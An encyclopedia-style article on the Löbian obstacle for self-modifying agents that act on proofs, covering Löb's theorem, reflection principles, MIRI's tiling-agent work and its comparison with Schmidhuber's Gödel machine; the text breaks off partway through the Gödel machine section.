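# The Löbian obstacle for self-trusting agents, compared with the Gödel machine and reflection principles in logic

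## Theories, provability and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying agents. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and one of its possible actions is to build another program or rewrite its own code. In the most obvious setup, the program cannot prove in general that a successor that reasons exactly as it does is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the problem in 2013 and named it after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem causes it.

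Some of the ideas behind the Löbian obstacle are older. Logicians have asked since the 1930s what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated a rule about trusting one's own future opinions, and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. How much of the obstacle was already known depends on what Löb's theorem rules out, and stating the theorem requires some background.

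### Theories, codes and the provability predicate

A theory here is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a computer can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A computer can therefore also check whether a list of sentences is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, plus induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is a scheme with one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but recognising one is a mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, or ZFC with the axiom of choice) is far stronger, and ZFC is more than enough for all ordinary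 mathematics. One can translate arithmetic into either ZF or ZFC, so the limits below hold for both.

The sentences of PA are about numbers, so Kurt Gödel used a code to make some of them about proofs as well. The code gives each symbol a number, then combines the numbers in a string of symbols into a single number, for instance by using the symbol numbers (plus one) as exponents of successive primes. If "0", "=" and "1" have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the string "0=1" becomes 2²·3³·5⁴, which is 67,500. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a number as well. Any code works as long as one can convert mechanically from string to number and back.

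Once sentences and proofs are coded as numbers, checking a proof is a calculation. For a theory T that contains PA, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers x and y exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y, and T can prove or refute each numerical instance of it. Adding "there is an x such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate. For a sentence φ, □φ stands for the claim that some number codes a proof of φ in T.

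The quantifier makes □φ easier to prove than ¬□φ. If φ has a proof, T can verify the proof's code and so prove □φ. If φ has no proof, there are infinitely many candidates to rule out, and no calculation can check them all. Peter Smith points out in his lecture notes on the website Logic Matters that a consistent theory of this kind in fact never proves ¬□φ for any φ. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that even one sentence has no proof would show that the theory is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

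### Consistent, sound, and provably so

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In arithmetic, the usual example of a contradiction is 0=1. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, because 0=1 is false, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Whether either of these things is true of T is separate from whether T proves it. An inconsistent theory proves that it is consistent, since it proves everything. A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. Logic Matters constructs one by adding the axiom "S is inconsistent" to a consistent theory S that includes PA. The new theory is consistent, because S does not prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the added axiom. But it proves that S contains a contradiction, and any contradiction in S is also one in the larger theory, so the new theory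 proves, falsely, that it is itself inconsistent. A proof in T that T is reliable is therefore worth little to anyone who doesn't already have some reason to trust T.

Consistency is easy to write in T's own language. The sentence Con(T) is ¬□(0=1). Soundness is harder. One would like a single sentence to the effect that every provable sentence is true, but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences of arithmetic. The substitute is an infinite list with one entry for each sentence φ:

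□φ → φ

The soundness schema, which logicians call local reflection, contains □φ → φ for each sentence φ. When φ is 0=1, the instance is □(0=1) → 0=1. T refutes 0=1, so in T this instance is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), which is the consistency statement Con(T).

Uniform reflection is a stronger schema, with one entry for each formula φ(x) that has a free variable:

for every number x, □φ(x) → φ(x)

Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for x into φ. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example that shows why the quantifier matters. Let A(g) be the formula "g does not code a proof of 0=1 in T". T proves that □A(g) holds for every g. The proof in T is by cases. If g does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(g) is provable. If g does code one, T is inconsistent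 and proves everything, including A(g). But T does not prove that A(g) holds for every g, because that statement is Con(T).

So a theory can prove "each instance has a proof" without proving the general statement. Uniform reflection lets us infer the general statement from this, for any formula. Local reflection also gives Con(T), by the shorter argument above, but in general it only lets us infer a single sentence from the fact that it has a proof. The two schemas also differ in strength when added to a theory repeatedly. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) covers this process for both.

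### Löb's theorem and its proof

T proves the instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema whenever it proves φ, because a conditional with a provable consequent is provable. By Löb's theorem, these are the only instances T proves: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel had used the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own unprovability, which a consistent theory cannot prove and which is therefore true. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that Henkin's sentence is provable. An anonymous referee suggested the general theorem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that referee was Henkin.

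The proof needs three facts about □, the derivability conditions. Löb's paper lists five, four of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, but three suffice. Authors number them in different orders, so names are safer:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Internal necessitation: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because, given a proof of φ in T, T can prove by calculation that it is a proof of φ. Distribution holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. Internal necessitation takes more work, because the argument for necessitation must be formalized within T, which requires some induction. PA has more than enough, but Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without the induction scheme, is too weak.

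The remaining ingredient is Gödel's diagonal lemma: for any formula C(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves that D holds if and only if C holds of D's own code. Let C(x) be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ". The lemma supplies a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

L can be read loosely as "if L is provable, then φ". The lemma guarantees only that T proves L equivalent to □L → φ, which is much weaker than the two having the same meaning, but the proof needs only the equivalence. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

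1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by distribution again.
6. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. L, from lines 8 and 2, since line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2.
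10. □L, from line 9 by necessitation.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ and don't use the assumption in line 1. Line 8 uses it to replace "φ is provable" with φ, and the conclusion follows from there. The theorem also answers Henkin's question. If T proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Löb closes the paper with a version in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is just what B asserts, so B is true, and so A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true. The argument doesn't use the word "not". The paradox arises because we can infer A from "A is true" for every A. When provability in T replaces truth, T can prove the corresponding implication, "if φ is provable, then φ", only if it already proves φ, which is Löb's theorem.

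T can also prove the theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this principle to the basic laws for □ gives a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA, meaning that it yields exactly the propositional principles about provability that PA proves no matter which arithmetic sentences replace the letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* adds that GL is decidable, so a computer can always determine whether a proposed principle is among them. Because GL is complete, no overlooked law of this kind could soften Löb's result, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to change the theory, the predicate or the demand.

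### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0=1, although it came first, in 1931. If T proves Con(T), it proves □(0=1) → 0=1, and so by Löb's theorem it proves 0=1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ, or equivalently that T together with ¬φ is consistent. The enlarged theory has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and T must prove φ. Löb's theorem adds that T cannot prove its own soundness for any sentence it does not already prove, including innocuous ones, of which 0=1 is only the most famous case.

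The result depends on how one writes "provable". In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a different predicate, which holds of φ when there is a proof of φ and no proof of ¬φ with a smaller code. If T is consistent, this predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T proves "0=1 is not provable" in Rosser's sense, because T has a proof that 0 and 1 differ and can also prove that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a proof of 0=1. Gödel's theorem does not apply to Rosser's predicate because the predicate fails to satisfy the derivability conditions, and it therefore lacks much of what one would want from a notion of proof.

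The theorem concerns only proofs in T, so it does not rule out establishing the consistency of T in some other way. Another theory may well prove Con(T), but this raises the question of why to trust that theory.

### Having a proof and knowing that there is one

Weaver illustrates the consequence for T with a machine that reasons in T and may perform a certain action once it has established a sentence A. If the machine is given a proof of A, it can check each line, establish A and act. Now suppose that the machine has built an assistant to look for proofs in T, and the assistant signals that it has found a proof of A. Even if the machine can establish that the assistant works correctly, it can conclude only □A from the signal. To infer A, it also needs □A → A, which by Löb's theorem T proves only if it already proves A. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line,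 even though the check is certain to succeed.

The machine can be in the same position with respect to its own future work, without an assistant. It might find a short argument that a proof of A exists, and even derive a procedure that would write the proof out, when the proof itself is too long for any computer to produce.

□A is still useful information. Suppose T proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical test", which is a modest part of soundness. Then whenever T proves □A, a proof of A exists, and a program that tries the numbers in order will eventually find it. But T does not supply the conditional □A → A in advance, for a sentence A that nobody has yet proved. This is awkward for a mathematician's assistant and much more serious for an agent that must approve a successor before the successor has proved anything.

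### Ordinals

Logicians responded to the limit by repeatedly adding soundness axioms to a theory, and they used ordinals to keep count of the additions beyond the finite numbers. Ordinals mark positions in a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty collection of members has a least member. After 0, 1, 2 and the rest comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) illustrates ω by taking the natural numbers in their usual order and moving 0 to the end, after all the others. The 0 then has infinitely many numbers before it but none immediately before it, which makes its position, ω, a limit, whereas ω+1 comes directly after ω and is a successor. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, because otherwise its terms would form a non-empty collection with no least member, but there may be no bound on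 its length in advance. From ω, the first step down can reach any finite number n, after which at most n steps remain. Gerhard Gentzen used the fact that descending sequences end to prove PA consistent in the 1930s. He assigned ordinals to proofs in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal, so a contradiction would produce an endless descent. The ordinals he needed are those below ε₀, the least α for which ω^α = α. PA can justify induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself, since it would then prove its own consistency.

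## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a MIRI draft of October 2013. Their agents share a goal, described by a sentence G, and each performs an act b only after proving that if it performs b, then G. Agent A0 reasons in a theory T0. Agent A1 reasons in a theory T1, and one of its possible acts is to build A0. A parent always has a higher number than its successor.

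A1 cannot demand a proof that building A0 leads to G, because A0 might search for a suitable act and never find one. Instead, A1 may build A0 only if T1 proves that building A0 leads to G or N, where N is a harmless default in which nothing important happens. In longer chains every agent uses this looser test, but the reasoning is the same.

### The parent's argument

Let do(b) mean "A0 performs b", and let □₀φ mean "T0 proves φ". A1 reads A0's source code and tries to establish each of the following in T1:

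1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 performs an act b only if □₀(do(b) → G).
2. If A1 builds A0 and A0 performs no act, then N.
3. For every act b, if □₀(do(b) → G), then do(b) → G.
4. If A1 builds A0, then every act A0 performs leads to G.
5. If A1 builds A0, then G or N.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how a program works, so A1 can derive them from the code, for instance by verifying that A0's motors stay off until a proof checker has accepted a proof. Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3, and step 5 from steps 2 and 4. The difficulty is in step 3, which infers "b leads to G" from "T0 proves that b leads to G". This inference is uniform reflection for T0, applied to a single formula.

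Suppose that T0 and T1 are the same theory T. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular act b only if it already proves do(b) → G. To prove step 3 for every act, A1 would have to prove that every act open to A0 leads to G, including the disastrous ones. A0 also reasons in T, so it could find the same proofs and perform a disastrous act.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with two registers that can each hold a number. Writing two numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12 pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and writing any other pair costs $1000. Here G is the $20 outcome and N is the $0 outcome. The right numbers are 2 and 6, but suppose A1 hasn't solved the equations and leaves that to A0.

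A1 can prove that A0 writes only pairs that T proves correct. It still has to rule out a wrong pair such as 3 and 5, which sum to 8 but multiply to 15 instead of 12. A1 can prove that T refutes 3×5 = 12, so if T also proved 3×5 = 12, it would be inconsistent. But A1 cannot rule this out, because T does not prove its own consistency. As far as A1 can prove, A0 might find a contradiction, derive from it that 3 and 5 are correct, and lose $1000. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise says that each agent must prove its successor's theory consistent, because in an inconsistent theory the successor could prove that any act achieves the goal.

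Suppose A0 instead added and multiplied the two numbers, and wrote them down only when the results were 8 and 12. A1 could approve this A0 while reasoning in T, because the code would guarantee that any pair it wrote was right. The obstacle appears when the successor relies on proofs, which it has reason to do when no short calculation can determine whether an act achieves the goal.

The people who design such an agent can accept it for a reason that the agent itself cannot use. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with a somewhat cleaner design. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes another action, along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes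 the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can therefore conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself into another agent of this design, with a new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T correctly describes the effects of the rewrite and proves that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one. The agent could then repeat its designers' argument if it could also use their belief that T is sound. But if T proved that premise for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would already prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst of all possible policies.

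The argument uses little that is specific to formal proof. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle. Their operator for "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" obeys the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem holds for it if the logic also allows self-referential sentences like the L in the theorem's proof. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, so every sentence becomes provable. KD45, a common logic of belief, has only the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but this is enough to make it inconsistent too.

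### The parent has to be stronger

A1 can complete its argument if T1 proves that T0 is sound. The simplest such T1 is T0 plus uniform reflection for T0. Then step 3 is an axiom of T1, and A1 can build A0. But an agent A2 needs a theory T2 that proves T1 is sound in order to build A1, and so on.

Fallenstein and Soares start from T0 = ZFC and add uniform reflection at each stage. An agent that reasons in T7 can rewrite itself into one that reasons in T6, and after seven rewrites it reasons in ZFC and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument. The theories are all consistent, assuming ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set whose existence is commonly assumed in set theory. Labelling the first agent's theory with an infinite ordinal allows more rewrites, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

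*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a post from 2012, turns the problem into a game. A player starts with a score of one, and an opponent, Professor Quirrell, shows it the source code of a program. The player can keep its score or double it by letting that program play the next round. A player that reasons in the seventh theory of a hierarchy built on PA can prove it safe to double when Quirrell offers a similar program that reasons in the sixth. The argument fails if Quirrell offers a copy of the player. So even if Quirrell offers a weaker program each time, the doubling stops after a fixed number of rounds.

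After each handover, the successor can also prove less than its parent could. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for each particular starting hydra, but only a stronger theory, such as PA with uniform reflection, proves the general statement that every strategy beats every hydra. A successor that reasons in PA would therefore lack a general fact that its parent could use, even if the rewrite was only meant to make the program a little faster.

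Some recent work on self-modifying software gets the missing proof strength from a checker outside the system. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program's modifications to itself should carry proofs, so that one can establish properties of a system even while it changes. *climber* applies this idea to theories. In the full version, a language model proposes new axiom schemas, each with a certificate of soundness, and a small kernel admits a schema only if its certificate passes a check in a separate metalanguage. Because the metalanguage stays outside the theory, the theory can become stronger over time, but only as far as the metalanguage can certify. The certificates do not establish that the metalanguage itself is sound.

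### Three demands on the parent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to satisfy three principles at once, which they call the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles. Dropping any one of them offers a way around the obstacle.

The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should not need to know which acts its successor will perform. If it could predict the successor in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. In the five-step argument, A0's acts therefore appear only inside statements of the form "for every act b". The principle is also a reason to study proofs, because a parent that cannot predict details needs to reason abstractly. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, which announces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but proofs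 are the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

Without the Vingean principle, A1 can work out that A0 will write 2 and 6, check that these numbers are correct, and approve A0 without step 3. But then A1 has solved the equations itself, so it has little reason to build A0.

Löb's theorem can even help when an agent predicts its successor. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in an endless series can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for −10, or continue. Continuing earns a small reward, which halves from one agent to the next, plus whatever the next agent's choice yields. Each agent reasons in PA, goes through a list of actions paired with payoffs, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least its paired payoff.

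Suppose that the first item on the next agent's list is the claim that exploding gives a payoff of more than −10. PA is consistent, so it does not prove this false claim, and the next agent will not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, the next agent would immediately find a proof of the claim and explode. The current agent cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot rule out the explosion. If the current agent's own list includes payoffs between −9 and 0, it quits, even though the next agent is harmless.

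Suppose instead that every list begins with continuing, for a payoff just below the sum of all the remaining rewards. If PA proves that all the agents continue, it also proves that each agent gets the payoff it looks for first. Every agent's first search then succeeds, and they all continue. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if "all agents continue" is provable, then all agents continue. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue, and so they do. The post calls this success fragile because it fails if an agent considers exploding before it reaches the right entry for continuing. It also violates the Vingean principle, because PA has proved what every successor will do.

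The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors of its own design, which can approve further such successors. If this is not required, A1 can still build agents with weaker theories until the countdown ends, or an agent too simple to need proofs. The argument for the principle is that most useful rewrites are small. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to modify itself regularly but usually leave most of its architecture intact. Fixing a slow subroutine gives an agent no reason to adopt a weaker theory, but an agent that must do so for every such fix will run out of theories.

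The naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself as part of the world, and so to judge building or rewriting an agent by the same test as any other act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that the obstacle is easy to avoid if one gives this up. One can divide acts into external ones, such as moving a robot arm, and internal ones, which change the agent's own code, and then use a split rule:

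- An external act is acceptable if performing it leads to G.
- An internal act is acceptable if, after it, the agent performs only acts that it has proved acceptable under this same rule.

To approve a rewrite under the split rule, A1 only has to prove that its successor will look for the right kind of proof before acting. This is step 1 with a different condition inside the □, and A1 can verify it from the successor's code. Step 3 is no longer needed, so the agent can keep the same theory through any number of rewrites. The agent never has to prove that this arrangement is safe, but someone who believes that T is sound can see that it is, because any external act that the successor proves acceptable will lead to G.

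It is hard to decide which acts are internal. Attaching a new processor, for example, is an act in the outside world that also changes the agent. If the rule forbids some change to the agent's own code, the agent might build an external device that makes the change for it. Building a separate agent in another machine is also an external act, so A1 has to prove that doing so leads to the goal, which brings back step 3. Fallenstein and Soares add that an advanced system might eventually spread itself over many computers, none of which alone would be "the agent".

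Using the lenient test for everything would remove the boundary, but the test would then accept every act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider such a test, in which an act b is acceptable if it leads to G, or if T proves that b is acceptable. The definition immediately gives "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable", and by Löb's theorem T then proves that b is acceptable, whatever b is. Even writing 3 and 5 in the registers passes. Contrary to what one might expect, a chain of such proofs need not end in an act that leads to G. The sentence "b is acceptable" is closely related to Henkin's sentence. The split rule avoids this result because a proof that an external act is acceptable has to show that the act leads to G.

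Weaver suggests another restriction, under which the successor serves as a theorem-proving assistant and cannot act. Similarly, a machine that rewrites itself may change only certain parts of its code. A smaller problem remains, which is how a machine can use a proof it hasn't checked line by line, and this has a partial remedy.

### Four desiderata, and "provably provable"

The 2013 draft lists four things that one would want from a self-modifying agent and that Löb's theorem makes difficult:

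- Indefinite tiling: each agent can approve a successor, without end, and no agent in the chain reasons in a theory weaker than some fixed minimum.
- Coherent quantified belief: if an agent proves that, for every number n, it can prove φ(n), then it also proves that φ(n) holds for every n.
- Reflective trust: an agent that has shown that it can prove a sentence can rely on that sentence without first writing out the proof.
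- Naturalistic trust: an agent can rely in the same way on a proof that another system has found, once it has established that the other system reasons as it does.

No consistent theory that contains PA can have coherent quantified belief, because Weaver's example about codes of proofs of 0=1 would then let the theory prove its own consistency. Weaver still thinks a weaker requirement is reasonable: an agent that proves that every instance of a general statement is provable should be allowed to act as if it had proved the statement itself, even if it never does.

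Because proving a sentence is distinct from having permission to act on it, one simple repair is to change only the rule for acting. Suppose a proof of A permits some act. Weaver proposes that a proof of □A should permit it too, and one can extend this to □□A, □□□A and so on. The theory gets no new axioms, so Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent. Anyone who believes the theory is sound can see that each of these permissions is safe.

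Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the rule with an automated theorem prover. The prover displays a lemma A, and the agent has established that the prover reasons in PA and displays only what it has proved. The agent can therefore prove □A. Suppose the agent can also prove that an act X is safe if A holds. It can then prove that this implication is provable, and by distribution it gets □(X is safe), which is enough for it to perform X. The same reasoning helps an agent that has run short of memory and finds in its notebook a result it proved a week earlier.

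But suppose the prover also uses the new rule. It displays A once it has proved A, or □A, or □□A, and so on, without displaying how many boxes there were. The agent can then prove only that the prover proved A with some number of boxes in front of it. This does not prove □A, □□A, or any other particular sentence on the permitted list, so the agent can't use the lemma. It could if the prover also displayed the number of boxes.

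Adding "A with some number of boxes" to the list of permitted sentences would not solve the problem. If a second system followed the enlarged rule, the agent would have only a proof that T proves that such a number exists, and it would still need the soundness of T to conclude that the number exists. Weaver describes a similar gap with a sentence of the form "A or □A". The act is fine if A is true or if A is provable, but the agent may be able to prove the disjunction without being able to prove A, □A, or A with any longer stack of boxes.

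Ignoring the boxes would be worse, because removing □ can turn a truth into a falsehood. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0=1. Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional gives "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is equivalent to saying that PA is inconsistent. An agent that treated the two conditionals as interchangeable could act on a false one.

The stacked rule doesn't let A1 build A0 either. To get permission, A1 would have to prove "if A1 builds A0, then G or N", perhaps with some fixed number of boxes in front. But it can prove only that if it builds A0, then whatever A0 does will have some number of boxes behind it. These boxes are inside the conditional, their number is unknown, and they belong to an act that A1 can't identify in advance. Weaver points out that delegating action is harder than using an assistant's result, because the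 parent has to affirm every judgement that its successor might make. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a 2015 MIRI workshop, the stacked rule solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle.

Fallenstein argues that an agent is in a sense right to refuse when the number of boxes is unknown. In a story that illustrates this, a young mathematician announces a surprising theorem. She accepts it because her thesis advisor does, and she has carefully established that they both use the same system of reasoning. Her advisor accepted it from an earlier advisor on the same grounds, and because their world has an infinite past, the chain goes back forever. Everyone in the chain has followed the rule, but nobody has ever proved the theorem, so the same story could be told about any statement, including 0=1.

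So something has to decrease along the chain until the chain reaches a person who has done the proof. In the hierarchy of theories, mathematical strength decreases. In the stacked rule, the number of boxes decreases, so the theory can stay the same throughout. For example, a prover that learns A from another prover displaying 1584 has to display at least 1585.

If a theory included its own soundness schema among its axioms, one could translate the story of the advisors into a formal proof that the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the story requires an infinite world, and that infinite worlds have many other problems, but PA and ZFC can reason about infinite worlds even if we live in a finite one.

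Naturalistic trust may also be too strong a requirement in some cases. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an act *a*. The agent can prove that its copy performs only acts it has proved safe, so it seems the agent could save computing time by also doing *a*. One reply to the post imagines a reliable predictor that tells the agent, "you are about to do *a*". If the agent could infer from this that *a* must be safe, it would do *a*, so the prediction would come true whatever act the predictor named. The post's author then added the condition that the copy must have decided without imitating another copy, or at least that any chain of imitators must end.

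## The Gödel machine and whether the obstacle applies to it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003; last revised in December 2006) gives a detailed design for a machine that can replace any part of its own software once it has proved that the replacement is useful. The design appeared ten years before the Löbian obstacle was named. Gödel's self-referring sentences inspired it, and Schmidhuber discusses what Gödel's theorems imply for it. The bibliography does not include Löb's 1955 paper.

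### How the machine works

The machine runs once, in a series of time steps. At each step its memory is in state s, a long string of bits, and the world is in state Env. The software p is stored in the same memory, so a program that writes to memory can overwrite p. At the start, p has two parts that run in parallel. The problem solver interacts with the world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve p.

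What counts as an improvement depends on a utility function u. In Schmidhuber's standard example, u is the expected sum of the rewards r from the present step to the last step T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The machine's lifetime includes the steps it spends searching for proofs, so the utility function u accounts for the time the search takes.

The proof searcher works in a theory A. Along with ordinary mathematics and probability, A has axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the utility function, the initial contents of memory and whatever the designers know about the environment. An axiom about rewards might state that the total goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The initial contents of memory include p, and p includes A, so p has to contain a complete description of itself. This is possible because a program can be written to print its own code.

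The searcher does not simply list all proofs in order of length, which would take far too long. It runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs with six special instructions:

- Add an axiom of A to the proof.
- Apply a rule of inference to earlier lines.
- Delete a line to free memory.
- Set *switchprog*, the program that would carry out a rewrite.
- Read part of the memory and add its contents to the proof as a theorem.
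- Check whether the proof has reached its goal.

None of these instructions can add an incorrect line to the proof, so verifying a finished proof is trivial. The reading instruction is unusual for a formal system because it lets the machine use an observation of its own memory as a theorem. If bits 6 to 9 of the memory are 1001 at a certain time step, the machine may use this fact without deriving it from the initial state. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

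The searcher's goal is a target theorem, which has the form

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, control passes to *switchprog*; otherwise p keeps running. The target theorem is that switching at t₁ has strictly higher expected utility than continuing to run p, which would go on looking for other candidates. Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, and if there is still time before t₁, the machine sets the bit to 1 and passes control to *switchprog* at t₁. *Switchprog* may then overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

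The designers assign a probability P(w) to each proof technique w, and the searcher divides its time among the techniques accordingly. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. The step limits double with each phase, so the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best technique would need alone. The constant can be enormous, but the searcher is part of p, so the machine may later replace it with a faster one.

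### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's main result is the global optimality theorem. If the utility function u can be written formally and the formal system A is consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one.

The proof is short. If the machine continues running p, it can still adopt any rewrite that the searcher finds later, so a proof that switching beats continuing must already take those alternatives to *switchprog* into account. Schmidhuber infers that the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a large one would help. The same argument applies to the worry that a harmless first rewrite might lead to a destructive second one. The utility of the first rewrite includes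 the effects of everything that follows from it, so a proof that it is useful also covers the later rewrites.

This proof needs a stronger assumption than consistency. Schmidhuber argues that if *switchprog* were not the best choice, a consistent A could not prove that it was. That is correct when A can settle the comparison by calculation, because A would then also prove that *switchprog* was not the best choice. But in general a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, so the theorem needs A to be sound, at least for target theorems. This also requires A's axioms about the hardware and the environment to be true.

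"Globally optimal" also has a limited meaning here, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the agent would get by continuing to search. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, so it makes a small, crude change to its plans. With a few more hours, it might have found a much better change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who describe Schmidhuber's work as a "spiritual forerunner" in their 2013 draft, also have doubts about global optimality. In their example, an asteroid impact is minutes away, and almost any rewrite that gets the machine out of the way is better than further search.

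Schmidhuber acknowledges that any theory that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. One can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves a target theorem. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

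*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the loss more precisely. A computer can list all the improvements that a given theory proves, but no computer can list all the true ones, so any machine that requires proof misses infinitely many of them. This alone may not matter much, because the missed improvements might all be strange programs that no engineer would propose. The Löbian obstacle would be more serious for the Gödel machine, because it concerns ordinary rewrites that leave most of the machine unchanged.

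### The Gödel machine as a suggester–verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares examined the question with their agent that takes its suggester's action only if a valid proof comes with it, and otherwise uses its fallback. They call this the suggester–verifier architecture. If EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after an observation o, and π(o) is the fallback action for o, the verifier requires a proof of

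EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π(o))

An action includes both what the agent does to the world and the code it has afterward, so an agent that does not change its code counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

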